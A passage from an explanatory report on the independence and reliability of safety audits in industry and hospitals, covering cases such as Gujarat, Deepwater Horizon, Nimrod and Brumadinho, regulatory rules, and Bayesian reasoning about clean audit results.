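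The estimate also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the average reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and accept a bribe as well. She would also still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose her again instead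 of being assigned an auditor at random.

Around 30% of the plants also filed no audit in a given year under either system. The researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants, which even independent auditors had no chance to report on.

The researchers tentatively estimate the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. In January 2015, the regulator issued a revised scheme that, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, included random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and re-checks by experts. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the regulator's staff can choose them. Two years is a short test, however, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks could eventually collude with the auditors.

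### When the auditor is an employee

A company can copy much of this for its own auditors. It can draw each site's audit team by lot from a central pool and refuse to let site managers veto anyone. It can pay for audits from a budget that the board approves, so that a site can't save money by asking for a shorter one. Drawing a new team every year may be too frequent for complicated plants, because each team has to learn how the plant works. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and suggest longer assignments in such cases.

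Re-checks carry over particularly well. At the invented plant, a second team could retest four of the 20 relief valves the auditors tested, within two weeks and without warning. The company would learn whether its auditors' results can be trusted, and the auditors would know they might be caught if they had only read the tags. But a re-check of the same valves can't reveal a problem the first team never looked for, such as a valve that is too small. It also works better for a pressure reading than for a judgement about whether a night crew is competent.

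Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy. Paying them for each finding instead would give them a reason to report trivial faults and to split one problem into several. A company that wants to reward accuracy should count both missed problems and false alarms, using only items that the second team has re-checked.

An employee's larger incentive is usually her career. The Gujarat auditors stood to lose a client or their certification, whereas an internal auditor may lose a promotion years later and never learn why. A company can have a board committee approve auditors' promotions and bar auditors from taking jobs at sites they have recently audited. These rules may discourage engineers from becoming auditors by making it harder to return to operations.

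In the Gujarat system, the regulator was separate from the plants and could shut them down, and a company has no internal equivalent. The board that receives the audit is also responsible for profits, and may not want to hear that a plant needs several weeks of repairs. Central funding makes the auditors independent of the site, but they still depend on the company.

The kind of dishonesty may differ too. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have invented numbers. An internal auditor at a refinery is more likely to give a colleague the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. Random assignment would weaken ties between auditors and the colleagues they audit, but we can't assume it would cut misleading reports by 80%.

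### What the board gets to read

Even when auditors are candid with each other, their worries may not reach the board. Van Gelderen (2017) studied internal audits in Dutch hospitals by sending a questionnaire to all 89, and about three quarters replied. The research team also interviewed 43 people at six hospitals, including managers, auditors, and members of the hospitals' executive and supervisory boards.

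At all six hospitals, the board started the audits and let a committee or department appoint the auditors, who were hospital employees. The auditors read documents, interviewed staff and visited the department. Only two boards received the full report of every audit. The others got a summary of the main points, or a letter with recommendations and the option to ask for the full report.

Board members thought the audits were effective. They valued hearing from doctors, nurses and other departments, and learning what was going wrong and why. One member described an audit that exposed a problem with double-checking medication. That member and the medical directors went to the department themselves and insisted on a change by the next day.

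The interviews were also good at revealing what the study calls "soft signals", such as an unsafe culture or colleagues who don't communicate. But board members said these were hard to turn into facts for a report, and the written reports left them out. For example, an auditor may sense that junior nurses are afraid to question a surgeon but be unable to prove it. If she reports only what she can prove, the board may learn about a missing signature but not about the nurses' fear.

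Auditors can report such signs if they say how strong the evidence is. The auditor at the invented plant might write that four of the six night workers she interviewed said they wouldn't stop a job without asking a supervisor, and that she doesn't know how common this is. The board can ask her about it when they meet without managers present.

The hospital study included only five board members, who were judging a system they had started themselves. It measured their opinion of the audits, not whether patients were safer. Two thirds of the hospitals in the survey audited each department only once every four years, so a reassuring report could be badly out of date.

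### Following a finding to closure

Hut-Mossel and colleagues report that audits of hospital care often reveal problems that the resulting improvements fail to solve. At the Dutch hospitals, the head of the audited department was responsible for following up the findings, while the board or a committee monitored progress. This arrangement is sensible as long as the person responsible for fixing a problem doesn't also decide whether the fix has worked.

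The Institute of Internal Auditors requires the final report to name the people responsible for dealing with the findings and the date by which they plan to finish. At the invented plant, the finding about the missing second check should go to the plant manager rather than the safety department, because he can hire operators and it can't. He says that recruitment will take three months. Because the danger is immediate, he also orders the crew not to open any pump at night until a second person has come in to check the valves.

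Three months later, the plant has hired more operators and rewritten the night roster. The manager reports that the action is complete. The auditor doesn't accept the roster as proof, because the old permits also had two signatures. She again checks the permits against the gate log, using ten randomly chosen night repairs since the change. In nine cases, both people were on site. In the tenth, the second operator had called in sick and the mechanic had gone ahead alone. She keeps the finding open until the plant has arranged cover for sickness and she has sampled the night repairs again.

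Auditors can insist on proof in the field that every finding about a critical control has been fixed. For lesser findings, such as a faded label, they can accept a photograph and re-check a random sample. If managers have declared 50 lesser findings closed, and auditors visit ten at random and find three not fixed, the best estimate is that about 15 of the 50 are still open, though with such a small sample the true number could be much lower or higher. The board learns more from this estimate than from the percentage of findings closed, which managers can raise by signing forms.

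The company also needs to agree in advance what happens when a deadline passes. At BP, sites could leave actions overdue with few consequences. An overdue finding about a critical control could, for example, go to the plant manager's superior after a week, to the chief executive after a month and to the board after three. A manager with a good reason for the delay, such as a part that takes a year to make, should have to ask someone more senior for an extension and explain how the plant will stay safe in the meantime. If nobody senior will sign to accept the risk, the plant should stop the activity.

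Managers may also reject a finding altogether. They are sometimes right to, since a repair can cost a lot and remove very little risk. A senior person should then accept the risk in writing and record the reasons, so that the next auditor can see that someone made a decision and check whether the reasons still apply.

Auditors shouldn't design the solution on their own. Hut-Mossel and colleagues found that audits started by hospital staff were more likely to bring lasting change, while the effect of audits imposed from outside faded over time. A night crew may know a better way to arrange a second check than the auditor does. An auditor who designs the new procedure alone will also be judging her own work at the next audit.

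### The audit of the Deepwater Horizon

BP audited the Deepwater Horizon in September 2009, seven months before the rig exploded. Transocean owned and operated the rig and BP leased it, so BP's auditors were independent of Transocean's managers. But BP was paying roughly half a million dollars a day for the rig and had its own reasons for wanting it to keep drilling.

The U.S. Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator examined the audit in their joint investigation of the disaster. BP's auditors had found 390 overdue maintenance jobs, which amounted to more than 3,500 hours of work. They had also reported problems with the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should seal the well in an emergency. Parts of it were overdue for the recertification that industry guidance called for every five years.

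The auditors also followed up the findings of the previous audit. Transocean, the company being audited, had declared a number of them closed, and BP had apparently accepted this without checking. Some of the problems had since come back, and others had never been properly repaired.

The 2009 audit was candid, and people at both companies knew its findings. The rig resumed operations anyway, and when the well blew out in April 2010, Transocean had still not recertified those parts of the blowout preventer. Transocean said it monitored the condition of the equipment and didn't need to take it apart on a fixed schedule. That may be a reasonable way to maintain machinery, but for a critical control like this one, someone with the authority to keep the rig idle should make the decision and put the reasons in writing.

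Investigators traced the blowout mainly to cement that failed to seal the bottom of the well and to a pressure test that people on the rig misread. They did not establish that the overdue maintenance caused it. The blowout preventer then failed to seal the well, and forensic examiners concluded that the drill pipe had buckled and moved off-centre, so the blades couldn't cut it cleanly. BP's auditors had visited before drilling of that well began. Better follow-up of their audit might have put the rig in better condition, but it could not have revealed the bad cement or the misread test.

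## External verification in high-hazard industries

After BP audited the Deepwater Horizon, the decision about the rig stayed with companies that would lose money if it stopped work. External verification brings in an outside body with its own access to evidence and right to report.

At the hypothetical chemical plant, an outside auditor could collect new evidence, for example by having ten relief valves taken down and tested instead of relying on the internal auditors' report. She could also compare the plant with others. An engineer who has visited thirty plants with similar vessels may know that most of them recalculate the size of their relief valves whenever throughput goes up, which nobody at this plant has thought of doing.

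If the law gives an external auditor the power, she can demand a gate log that the plant manager is slow to hand over, and forbid night work on the pumps until a second operator arrives. She can also report to someone other than management, such as a regulator, an insurer or the people who live next to the plant.

### Who pays, what they can see and who gets the results

Few outside bodies can do all of this. The main kinds differ in who pays them, how much they can see and what they may publish.

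| Outside body | Who pays | Access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | The company it certifies | What the contract allows, usually on agreed dates | The public sees a certificate, the company gets the report |
| UK offshore verifier | The operator | Equipment on the operator's list of critical items, and its records | The operator, which must keep the records for the regulator |
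| US nuclear peer review | Nuclear operators, through membership fees | Wide access, by the members' consent | The operator's management, in confidence |
| Government inspector | Taxpayers, or operators through fees | A legal right to enter, see records and question people | The regulator, which can publish enforcement action |
| Monitor | The company | What the court order or the board's terms allow | The court or the board, and the public if the terms say so |

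A certification body audits a company against a published standard, such as ISO 45001 for managing health and safety at work. The certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter visits in between. Customers see the certificate and what it covers, but not the findings, so they can't tell a company that passed easily from one that barely passed. A company that finds its certifier too strict can hire another, and the Gujarat experiment showed that this kind of choice can make auditors less honest.

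Britain's offshore scheme is much closer to an audit of critical controls. Since the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain has required each operator to write a safety case and list the equipment that could cause a major accident if it failed, or that is meant to prevent or limit one. The list typically includes fire pumps and blowout preventers. An independent and competent person comments on the list, then examines whether the equipment is suitable and in good repair. This verifier can't stop production, but the operator must record any reservations the verifier has about the list, and government inspectors can read the record. The verifier must be independent of the managers responsible for the equipment but doesn't have to come from an outside firm, though operators commonly hire companies such as Lloyd's Register or DNV.

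American nuclear operators review each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at a power station roughly every two years. They watch people work and grade the station, and the industry's insurer takes the grade into account when it sets premiums. The reviewers have a selfish reason to be strict, because an accident at any American reactor could turn the public against the whole industry.

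The institute keeps its grades and reports confidential. Engineers may speak more openly when they don't expect their words to be published, but people living near a station can't find out its grade. Reviewers from the same industry may also share its assumptions, and the Davis-Besse station had the top grade before its near miss.

Government inspectors have the strongest powers but often little time, as the superficial inspection of Piper Alpha showed. A monitor can stay for years and check whether repairs last. Courts can impose one in a criminal case, as when BP pleaded guilty over the Deepwater Horizon and accepted a process safety monitor for four years. Boards can also hire one voluntarily. Either way, the monitor's terms usually focus on the previous failure.

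### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, which reported in 2009, traces the danger to designs and modifications from the 1960s onwards that let fuel come into contact with pipes at 400 degrees (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

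Three organisations backed the claim, made in a safety case, that the Nimrod aircraft was safe. The Ministry of Defence operated the Nimrods and paid BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, to write the safety case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had once been part of the ministry, acted as independent adviser.

In the Nimrod safety case, BAE's staff left 40% of the risks open or badly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230. They did not mention the missing fire suppression, although fuel and very hot pipes lay close together. They worked without the engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed.

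QinetiQ should have caught this, but the official review found that its staff had supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. The ministry accepted the work during a PowerPoint session. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a specialist who advised Britain's safety regulator on the lessons of the case, describes a ministry distracted by years of cuts and reorganisation. Its Nimrod team was overworked, and it was widely assumed that the aircraft must be safe because of its long record. The task became finding old documents to show this, when it should have been looking for gaps.

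Each organisation lacked a different kind of independence. BAE was judging a design it had inherited, for a customer that expected to hear that the aircraft was safe. QinetiQ had no such stake in the design, but it supported BAE's conclusion without collecting any evidence of its own. The ministry could have challenged both companies, but it also had to keep the fleet flying during a war, and no regulator free of that pressure oversaw it. Human Factors 101 lists independent oversight among the review's four principles for a better system, and the ministry set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

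Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces to stop outsourcing safety cases and write them in-house, with maintainers and operators playing a major part. This is compatible with independence because it separates two jobs that the Nimrod contracts had mixed up. The people who know the aircraft best should describe its dangers, and someone else should then challenge what they wrote. Haddon-Cave cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who thought the skill of challenging a safety case's assumptions was too often missing.

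Even a skilled auditor has to check the right things. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check how the document had been produced rather than whether its argument was sound. It cites a former railway inspector who made the same complaint at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". An auditor who spent a morning with the engineers at RAF Kinloss could have asked about the Nimrod's history of fuel leaks and where the fuel went.

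### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection and certification company, had signed a declaration that the dam was stable. Brazilian rules required such declarations, and Vale chose and paid the firm that signed them.

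Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the dam's strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0 the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of about 1.09 for the case in which the wet waste suddenly loses strength and starts to flow like a liquid, below a commonly recommended minimum of 1.3. The margin matters because nobody can measure the strength of wet waste exactly. If the real strength is 10% lower than the estimate, a factor of 1.3 drops to 1.17, but a factor of 1.09 drops to 0.98 and the dam fails.

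In May 2018, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, the firm assessing Vale's Brumadinho dam, wrote in an email that the dam would probably fall short of the minimum safety factor of 1.3 and that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign the stability declaration. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign anyway. The firm then accepted a lower minimum and signed. The email later became evidence in the criminal investigation.

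Experts whom Vale's lawyers hired to find the technical cause of the collapse reported that the dam had shown no obvious signs of distress beforehand. The main warning was the calculation, but the declaration certified the dam as stable.

Unlike QinetiQ, which had signed without enough evidence, TÜV SÜD signed despite the evidence it had. Its engineers were not independent of Vale, which could replace the firm and also gave it other consulting work. In a 2022 lawsuit, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies with shares traded in America, accused Vale of manipulating dam audits and obtaining false stability declarations. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

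A regulator could protect readers of stability declarations by choosing the engineers itself and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. It could also make the engineers publish the dam's factor of safety. People in the canteen below the dam could have learned from a figure of 1.09, against a recommended 1.3, how small the margin was, which they couldn't learn from the word "stable".

### Random inspections in California

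Nimrod and Brumadinho were disasters, so they can't show how outside checks perform in general. The effect of ordinary inspections is also hard to measure, because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. An unusually bad year rarely repeats, so injuries would probably fall afterwards even if the inspectors did nothing. Comparing those workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look less effective than they are, because the inspected workplaces were more dangerous to begin with. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after researchers match similar workplaces or adjust for their differences.

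California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for the same random selection but were not chosen. Because the selection was random, a later difference in injuries between the two groups is likely to be due to the inspections.

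In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The lower costs suggest that managers had not simply discouraged workers from reporting sprains and small cuts. That would have reduced the injury count more than the costs, because most of the money goes on serious injuries. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, jobs, wages or the firms' survival, although a study of this size could miss a small one.

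The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme that also selected workplaces at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they again found about 9% fewer serious injuries, this time over five years. They estimated that the inspectors could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by choosing different workplaces.

This study is the best evidence that outside inspection makes work safer, but it concerns injuries, not catastrophes. Repeating it for explosions would be hard because they are rare. If 409 inspected plants and 409 uninspected ones each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion per year, researchers would expect about two explosions in each group over five years, and a 9% reduction would be too small to detect.

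The Californian inspectors could also order repairs and impose fines, which a certifier or a peer reviewer can't do. The results are therefore weak evidence about outsiders who can only advise. They also don't show whether the inspectors' discoveries or the threat of a fine had more effect.

### BP's independent monitor

The Baker Panel proposed an independent monitor for BP, rather than a single inspection, because the company's refineries had repeatedly cleared their backlogs and then let them grow back. In 2007 BP appointed Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel, to monitor its five American refineries for five years. He reported to the board every year on how far BP had carried out the panel's recommendations. He broadly found that BP was making real progress but still had work to finish.

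Government inspectors judged one of those refineries, Texas City, more harshly. In October 2009, more than four years after the explosion there, OSHA cited BP for 270 failures to correct hazards it had agreed to fix, and for 439 new wilful violations. OSHA proposed fines of $87.4 million, then the largest in its history. BP disputed the citations, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards.

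The monitor and the inspectors could both have been right, because a refinery can improve a great deal from a very poor start and still have hundreds of defects. Wilson was measuring progress against a plan, while OSHA was comparing the refinery with the law. A board that heard only about progress might have underestimated how much danger remained. Wilson knew exactly what the panel had wanted, but its recommendations were partly his own, so he was badly placed to judge whether they were the right ones.

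His job also covered only BP's refineries, not its offshore drilling, and he had held it for about three years when the Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010. The refineries may well have become safer while he monitored them, but BP was also spending heavily on repairs and facing OSHA's scrutiny in those years, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement was due to his monitoring.

### Third-party audits of American chemical plants

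American refineries and many chemical plants may use their own staff for compulsory process safety audits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has spent almost a decade deciding whether some of them should have to hire outsiders. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the agency introduced a third-party audit requirement in 2017, under President Obama, with compliance dates in 2021 and 2022. It withdrew the requirement in December 2019, under President Trump, then reinstated it in March 2024, under President Biden, giving plants until 10 May 2027 to comply.

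The 2024 version of the EPA's rule requires third-party audits at facilities that have reported accidents, according to AIHA (2026), an association of occupational health specialists. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and on 24 February 2026 it proposed changes. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) describes two options the agency is considering for third-party audits. It could abolish the requirement but continue to use such audits in enforcement agreements. Or it could limit the requirement to facilities with two reportable accidents in five years, loosen or otherwise change the terms on auditor independence and board reporting, and end the requirement ten years after the first compliance date.

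In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). In late September, the environmental law group Earthjustice was still campaigning against the change and describing it as a proposal (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*). The 2024 rule stands until the EPA issues a final rule, and plants have about seven months left before the May 2027 deadline.

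The two-accident option would leave out most plants that have an accident. A fairly dangerous plant, with a 1 in 20 chance of a reportable accident each year, has about a 23% chance of at least one accident in five years but only about a 2% chance of two or more. Under this option, a plant would not need an outside audit even if its first reportable accident killed fifteen people. Even the 2024 rule mostly requires outside audits only after something has gone wrong, which is late for a plant like Longford, where a single explosion did the damage.

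The EPA argues that it should remove burdensome requirements when no specific data show that they reduce accidents, and it estimates that the whole package of changes would save more than $230 million a year. It is right that such data are lacking for third-party audits, but there could be no results to study because no plant has had to follow either the 2017 requirement or the 2024 one. The agency withdrew the first before it took effect, and the second has not taken effect yet.

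Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 chemical incidents, with 113 deaths, since 2004 at facilities under the EPA's programme. Those figures show that the hazard is real, but not how many incidents an outside auditor would have prevented. The agency could find out by requiring third-party audits at a random half of the plants that report an accident, then having inspectors re-check the critical controls at all of those plants, audited or not.

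### Third-party audits of American offshore operators

Oil and gas companies in US federal waters must already have a safety management system and have it audited by an outside organization. eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the online edition of the rules, defines the auditor as an "independent third-party organization" with proven competence. A separate accreditation body checks the audit firms, and the offshore safety regulator approves that body.

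The Code of Federal Regulations section *What are the auditing requirements for my SEMS program?* requires the audit team's leader to come from the audit firm and have no affiliation with the operator, but allows the other members to be the operator's own staff. The leader may therefore be the only outsider on the team and depend on several of the operator's staff for evidence.

The regulator has powers that the audit firms lack. Its inspectors can visit at random and look at the audit records. If an accident or an inspection raises concerns, the regulator can order another third-party audit at the operator's expense or do one itself, according to the Code of Federal Regulations section *May BSEE direct me to conduct additional audits?*. These powers partly offset the weakness of having the operator pay the auditor.

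Under the rules, the system's goal is to ensure that everyone on a facility follows the operator's own policies and procedures. The rules also require an analysis of the platform's hazards and written arrangements for testing critical equipment, so an auditor has grounds to look beyond compliance. But the auditor doesn't have to confirm that each critical item works, which is the British verifier's main task.

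A rule published in June 2026 updated some of the industry standards that offshore operators must follow. Operators have had to comply since 10 August, according to PolicyRisk's *Interior Updates Offshore Measurement Rules for Safety*. The requirement for independent auditors remains in place. BSEE's *2025 Regulatory Agenda Table* (2025) listed a broader revision of the safety management rules among the regulator's plans in July 2025.

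The other change is to the regulator itself, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which was created in response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Until 2010 a single agency handled both offshore leasing and safety. The government broke it up partly because those missions conflicted, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE*. In July 2026 the Interior Secretary signed an order that reunited leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration.

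The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* lists better safety and oversight among the reasons for the merger. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Democrats and environmentalists see the merger as a reversal of the reforms that followed the disaster. The merger doesn't change who audits a platform, but the officials who can order an extra audit now work for an agency that also wants companies to lease the seabed and drill. One early sign of trouble would be those officials ordering fewer extra audits while inspectors still find as many problems as before.

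## How much a clean audit should reassure

A plant may still have a serious hidden defect after a clean audit. How much the report should lower anyone's concern depends on the audit's detection probability, the chance that the auditors would have reported the defect if it existed. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, combines that chance with what people believed before the audit. If defective plants get clean reports almost as often as sound plants do, a clean report should change people's beliefs very little.

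### One clean report

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has 1,000 chemical plants, and 200 of them (20%) have a serious hidden defect. Auditors visit every plant. They give 90% of the sound plants a clean report and raise a false alarm at the other 10%. They detect the defect at 60% of the defective plants.

Of the 800 sound plants, 720 get a clean report, as do 80 of the 200 defective ones. That makes 800 clean reports, 80 of them wrong, so a plant with a clean report has a 10% chance of a serious defect, down from 20% before the audit.

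If the auditors detect only 15% of the defects, they give a clean report to 170 defective plants along with the same 720 sound ones. The chance that a plant with a clean report is defective is then 170 out of 890, or about 19%, barely below the 20% chance before the audit, although the report might look the same. With a detection probability of 10%, sound and defective plants would get clean reports equally often, and the chance would stay at 20%. Being reassured by that audit would be an example of what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

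If p is the chance of a defect before the audit, d is the chance that the audit finds an existing defect, and c is the chance that a sound plant gets a clean report, the chance of a defect after a clean report is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c].

The same audit can have a different d for each defect. At the invented plant from earlier sections, an auditor who compares serial numbers with certificates is likely to notice a missing certificate. She has almost no chance of noticing that the relief valve is too small, because valve size isn't in her criteria. She also examines only a sample of the valves, which lowers d further.

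### A second clean report

The company sends a second audit team to the 800 plants with clean reports. Suppose that this team also clears 90% of sound plants and detects 60% of defective ones, and that its errors are independent of the first team's. It clears 648 of the 720 sound plants and 32 of the 80 defective ones. After two clean reports, the chance that a plant is defective is 32 out of 680, or about 5%.

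If the second team catches only 15% of the defects that the first team missed, it clears 68 of the 80 defective plants. The chance of a defect is then 68 out of 716, about 9.5%, so the second audit hardly helped. This can happen even if the second team is as good as the first, because a team that finds 90% of the defects the first team found and 15% of those it missed still detects 60% of all defects.

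Similar auditors are likely to produce this result because they tend to miss the same things for the same reasons. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, discuss the same problem in arguments about software safety. They call two arguments independent if each alone gives 90% confidence in a claim and together they give 99%, and they think this is unlikely in practice. They describe giving the same evidence to two teams that don't communicate. That could protect against one team's slip in reasoning, but a false certificate in the evidence would mislead both teams.

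Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out the mathematics of a "multi-legged" argument, which supports one claim in two or more ways. Their claim was that a simplified software safety system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The first leg was a long series of tests without a failure. These tests relied on an oracle, a way of judging whether each output is correct. The second leg was a successful check that the software matched its specification. The oracle and the specification could each be wrong, and a mistake in one made a mistake in the other more or less likely, depending on the numbers they chose.

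In one example, the specification and the oracle each had an 80% chance of being correct, but their mistakes tended to occur together. Testing alone left a 7.4% chance that the claim was false, the check alone left 12%, and the two together left 6.2%, so the check added very little for anyone who already had the test results. In another example, the oracle was more likely to be right when the specification was wrong, so testing and the check helped cover each other's weaknesses. Each alone left a 12% chance that the claim was false, and the two together left 4.5%. The examples differ in other ways too, but when Littlewood and Wright varied only the link between the two kinds of mistake, a stronger link left more doubt.

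They also found cases where good test results lowered confidence. In one, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run also suggested that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, couldn't recognise failures. They had searched for numbers that would produce such odd results, and they take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce them.

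A long run of clean audits can raise the same suspicion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an auditor passes everything, and otherwise she performs like the first team above. After she gives one plant ten clean reports in a row, the chance that she passes everything rises to 78%, and the chance that the plant has a defect is still about 16%.

A company that pays for a second audit will learn more if the second team works differently from the first. If the first team read the valves' certificates, the second could remove the valves and test them. The second team should also reach its conclusions before it sees the first team's report.

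### How reassurance fades

An audit is "both a sample and snapshot", according to Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety*, which summarizes Allford's 2014 survey of process safety professionals. Even if the auditors missed nothing, the plant can change the day after they leave.

Suppose a plant has a 10% chance of a serious defect after its clean audit, and each month there is a 1% chance that some change introduces a new one that nobody notices. After a year, the chance that the plant has at least one serious defect is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99^12, or about 20%, the same as before the audit. After three years, the longest gap American rules allow between process safety audits, the chance is about 37%.

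A real plant doesn't deteriorate at such a steady rate. The invented plant's relief valve became too small on the day the managers raised throughput, which made the previous week's audit of its size worthless. The same audit's conclusions about padlocks might have stayed sound for months. A board can therefore ask which of the auditors' conclusions still hold after the changes since their visit. A large change to a critical control is a reason to audit it again straight away.

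About 86% of respondents to Allford's survey thought internal auditing was effective, and about 30% would consider a major accident after an audit to be a failure of the audit. A single accident is weak evidence about the quality of an audit. In the example with 60% detection, one in ten plants with a clean report has a serious defect, so we should expect an occasional accident at such plants. Several accidents after clean audits by the same team would be much stronger evidence that the team misses serious defects.

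### What researchers have measured

In *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments*, Bigelow and Robson (2005) reviewed research on the checklists and scoring methods that auditors use. They looked for evidence that audits are reliable (repeated audits give similar results) and valid (an audit measures what it is supposed to measure). They found too little research for a full systematic review, and much of it was weak.

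In the most careful test of reliability, two auditors separately scored the same four workplaces against up to 102 requirements. Both had doctorates and more than 15 years' experience, and they had helped to design the audit method, but their agreement was poor. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.12 and 0.28 for the four workplaces. The auditors had only one day at each site and weren't allowed to compare notes, so an ordinary audit team might give more consistent results, although auditors who talk to each other can also agree on the same mistake.

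Agreement between auditors looked better at hazardous sites, though the tests were less strict. Two auditors at an ammonia storage facility scored 51 topics from 0 to 10, and 85% of their scores were within a point of each other. Two teams at a Californian marine terminal gave nearly the same average scores in six areas out of seven, but they had taken the same training course and their visits overlapped. None of the studies in the review checked whether repeating an audit soon afterwards gives the same result.

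Even if auditors agreed with each other, they could all be overlooking the same important thing, such as valve sizes. There is also little evidence on whether audit ratings reflect actual safety. In the South African mine rating scheme described earlier, 58% of mines had the top rating, five stars, in 1986, yet several five-star mines regularly had several deaths a year. The scheme awarded 260 points for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for compliance that auditors observed. Mines with more stars had slightly lower death rates, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance.

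Another study compared audit results from PRIMA, an audit method for major-hazard sites, with accident data from six sites in four European countries. It found no relationship between audit results and lost-time injuries or leaks, but a strong one with the accidents that workers reported in a questionnaire. The researchers trusted the questionnaire more because the sites had counted injuries and leaks in different ways. Bigelow and Robson regard the findings as generally very positive. That seems generous, since leaks are the measure closest to a major accident and six sites are too few for a firm conclusion.

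Bigelow and Robson say they may have missed engineering studies, and their review is two decades old. None of the research they describe gives the probability that an audit will detect a problem, which is the number a board needs most.

### An internal audit system in a Dutch hospital

Radboud university hospital in Nijmegen was accredited for the second time in 2006, the same year a serious failure of care came to light there, according to the study protocol *Effects of auditing patient safety in hospital care*. The earlier audits had checked whether the preconditions for good care were in place. The hospital then redesigned its audits to look more closely at professional practice, leadership, teamwork and patient outcomes.

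*Effects of patient safety auditing in hospital care* (Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues, 2018) tested whether new hospital audits made patients safer. In each of eight departments, a trained team of hospital staff interviewed 35 to 55 people and reported the problems it found. The department then wrote an improvement plan. The researchers measured safety three months before each audit and fifteen months after it.

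The main measure was adverse events, meaning injuries that were caused by care rather than disease and led to disability, death or a longer stay. Independent doctors looked for these in 870 records of patients at higher risk.

| | Before the audit | 15 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adverse event | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Patients with a preventable adverse event | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Patients' rating of safety, from 1 to 4 | 3.36 | 3.61 |
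| Medication safety checks passed on the wards | 92.0% | 99.1% |

The drops in adverse events were small enough to be due to chance. Death rates, safety culture and overall team climate showed no clear change. Patients' ratings of safety improved, but only 37% of patients answered the last survey, compared with 60% for the first. The improvement on the wards is also uncertain, because the researchers tested eleven aspects of ward safety and only medication safety and information security improved. Both gains were barely statistically significant.

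The study could easily have missed a real benefit. It would have needed 40 to 60 departments to have a good chance of detecting a 30% fall in adverse events. The doctors agreed only moderately on what counted as an adverse event, with a kappa of 0.43. The study also had no comparison group, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the audits from the effects of other changes in the hospital.

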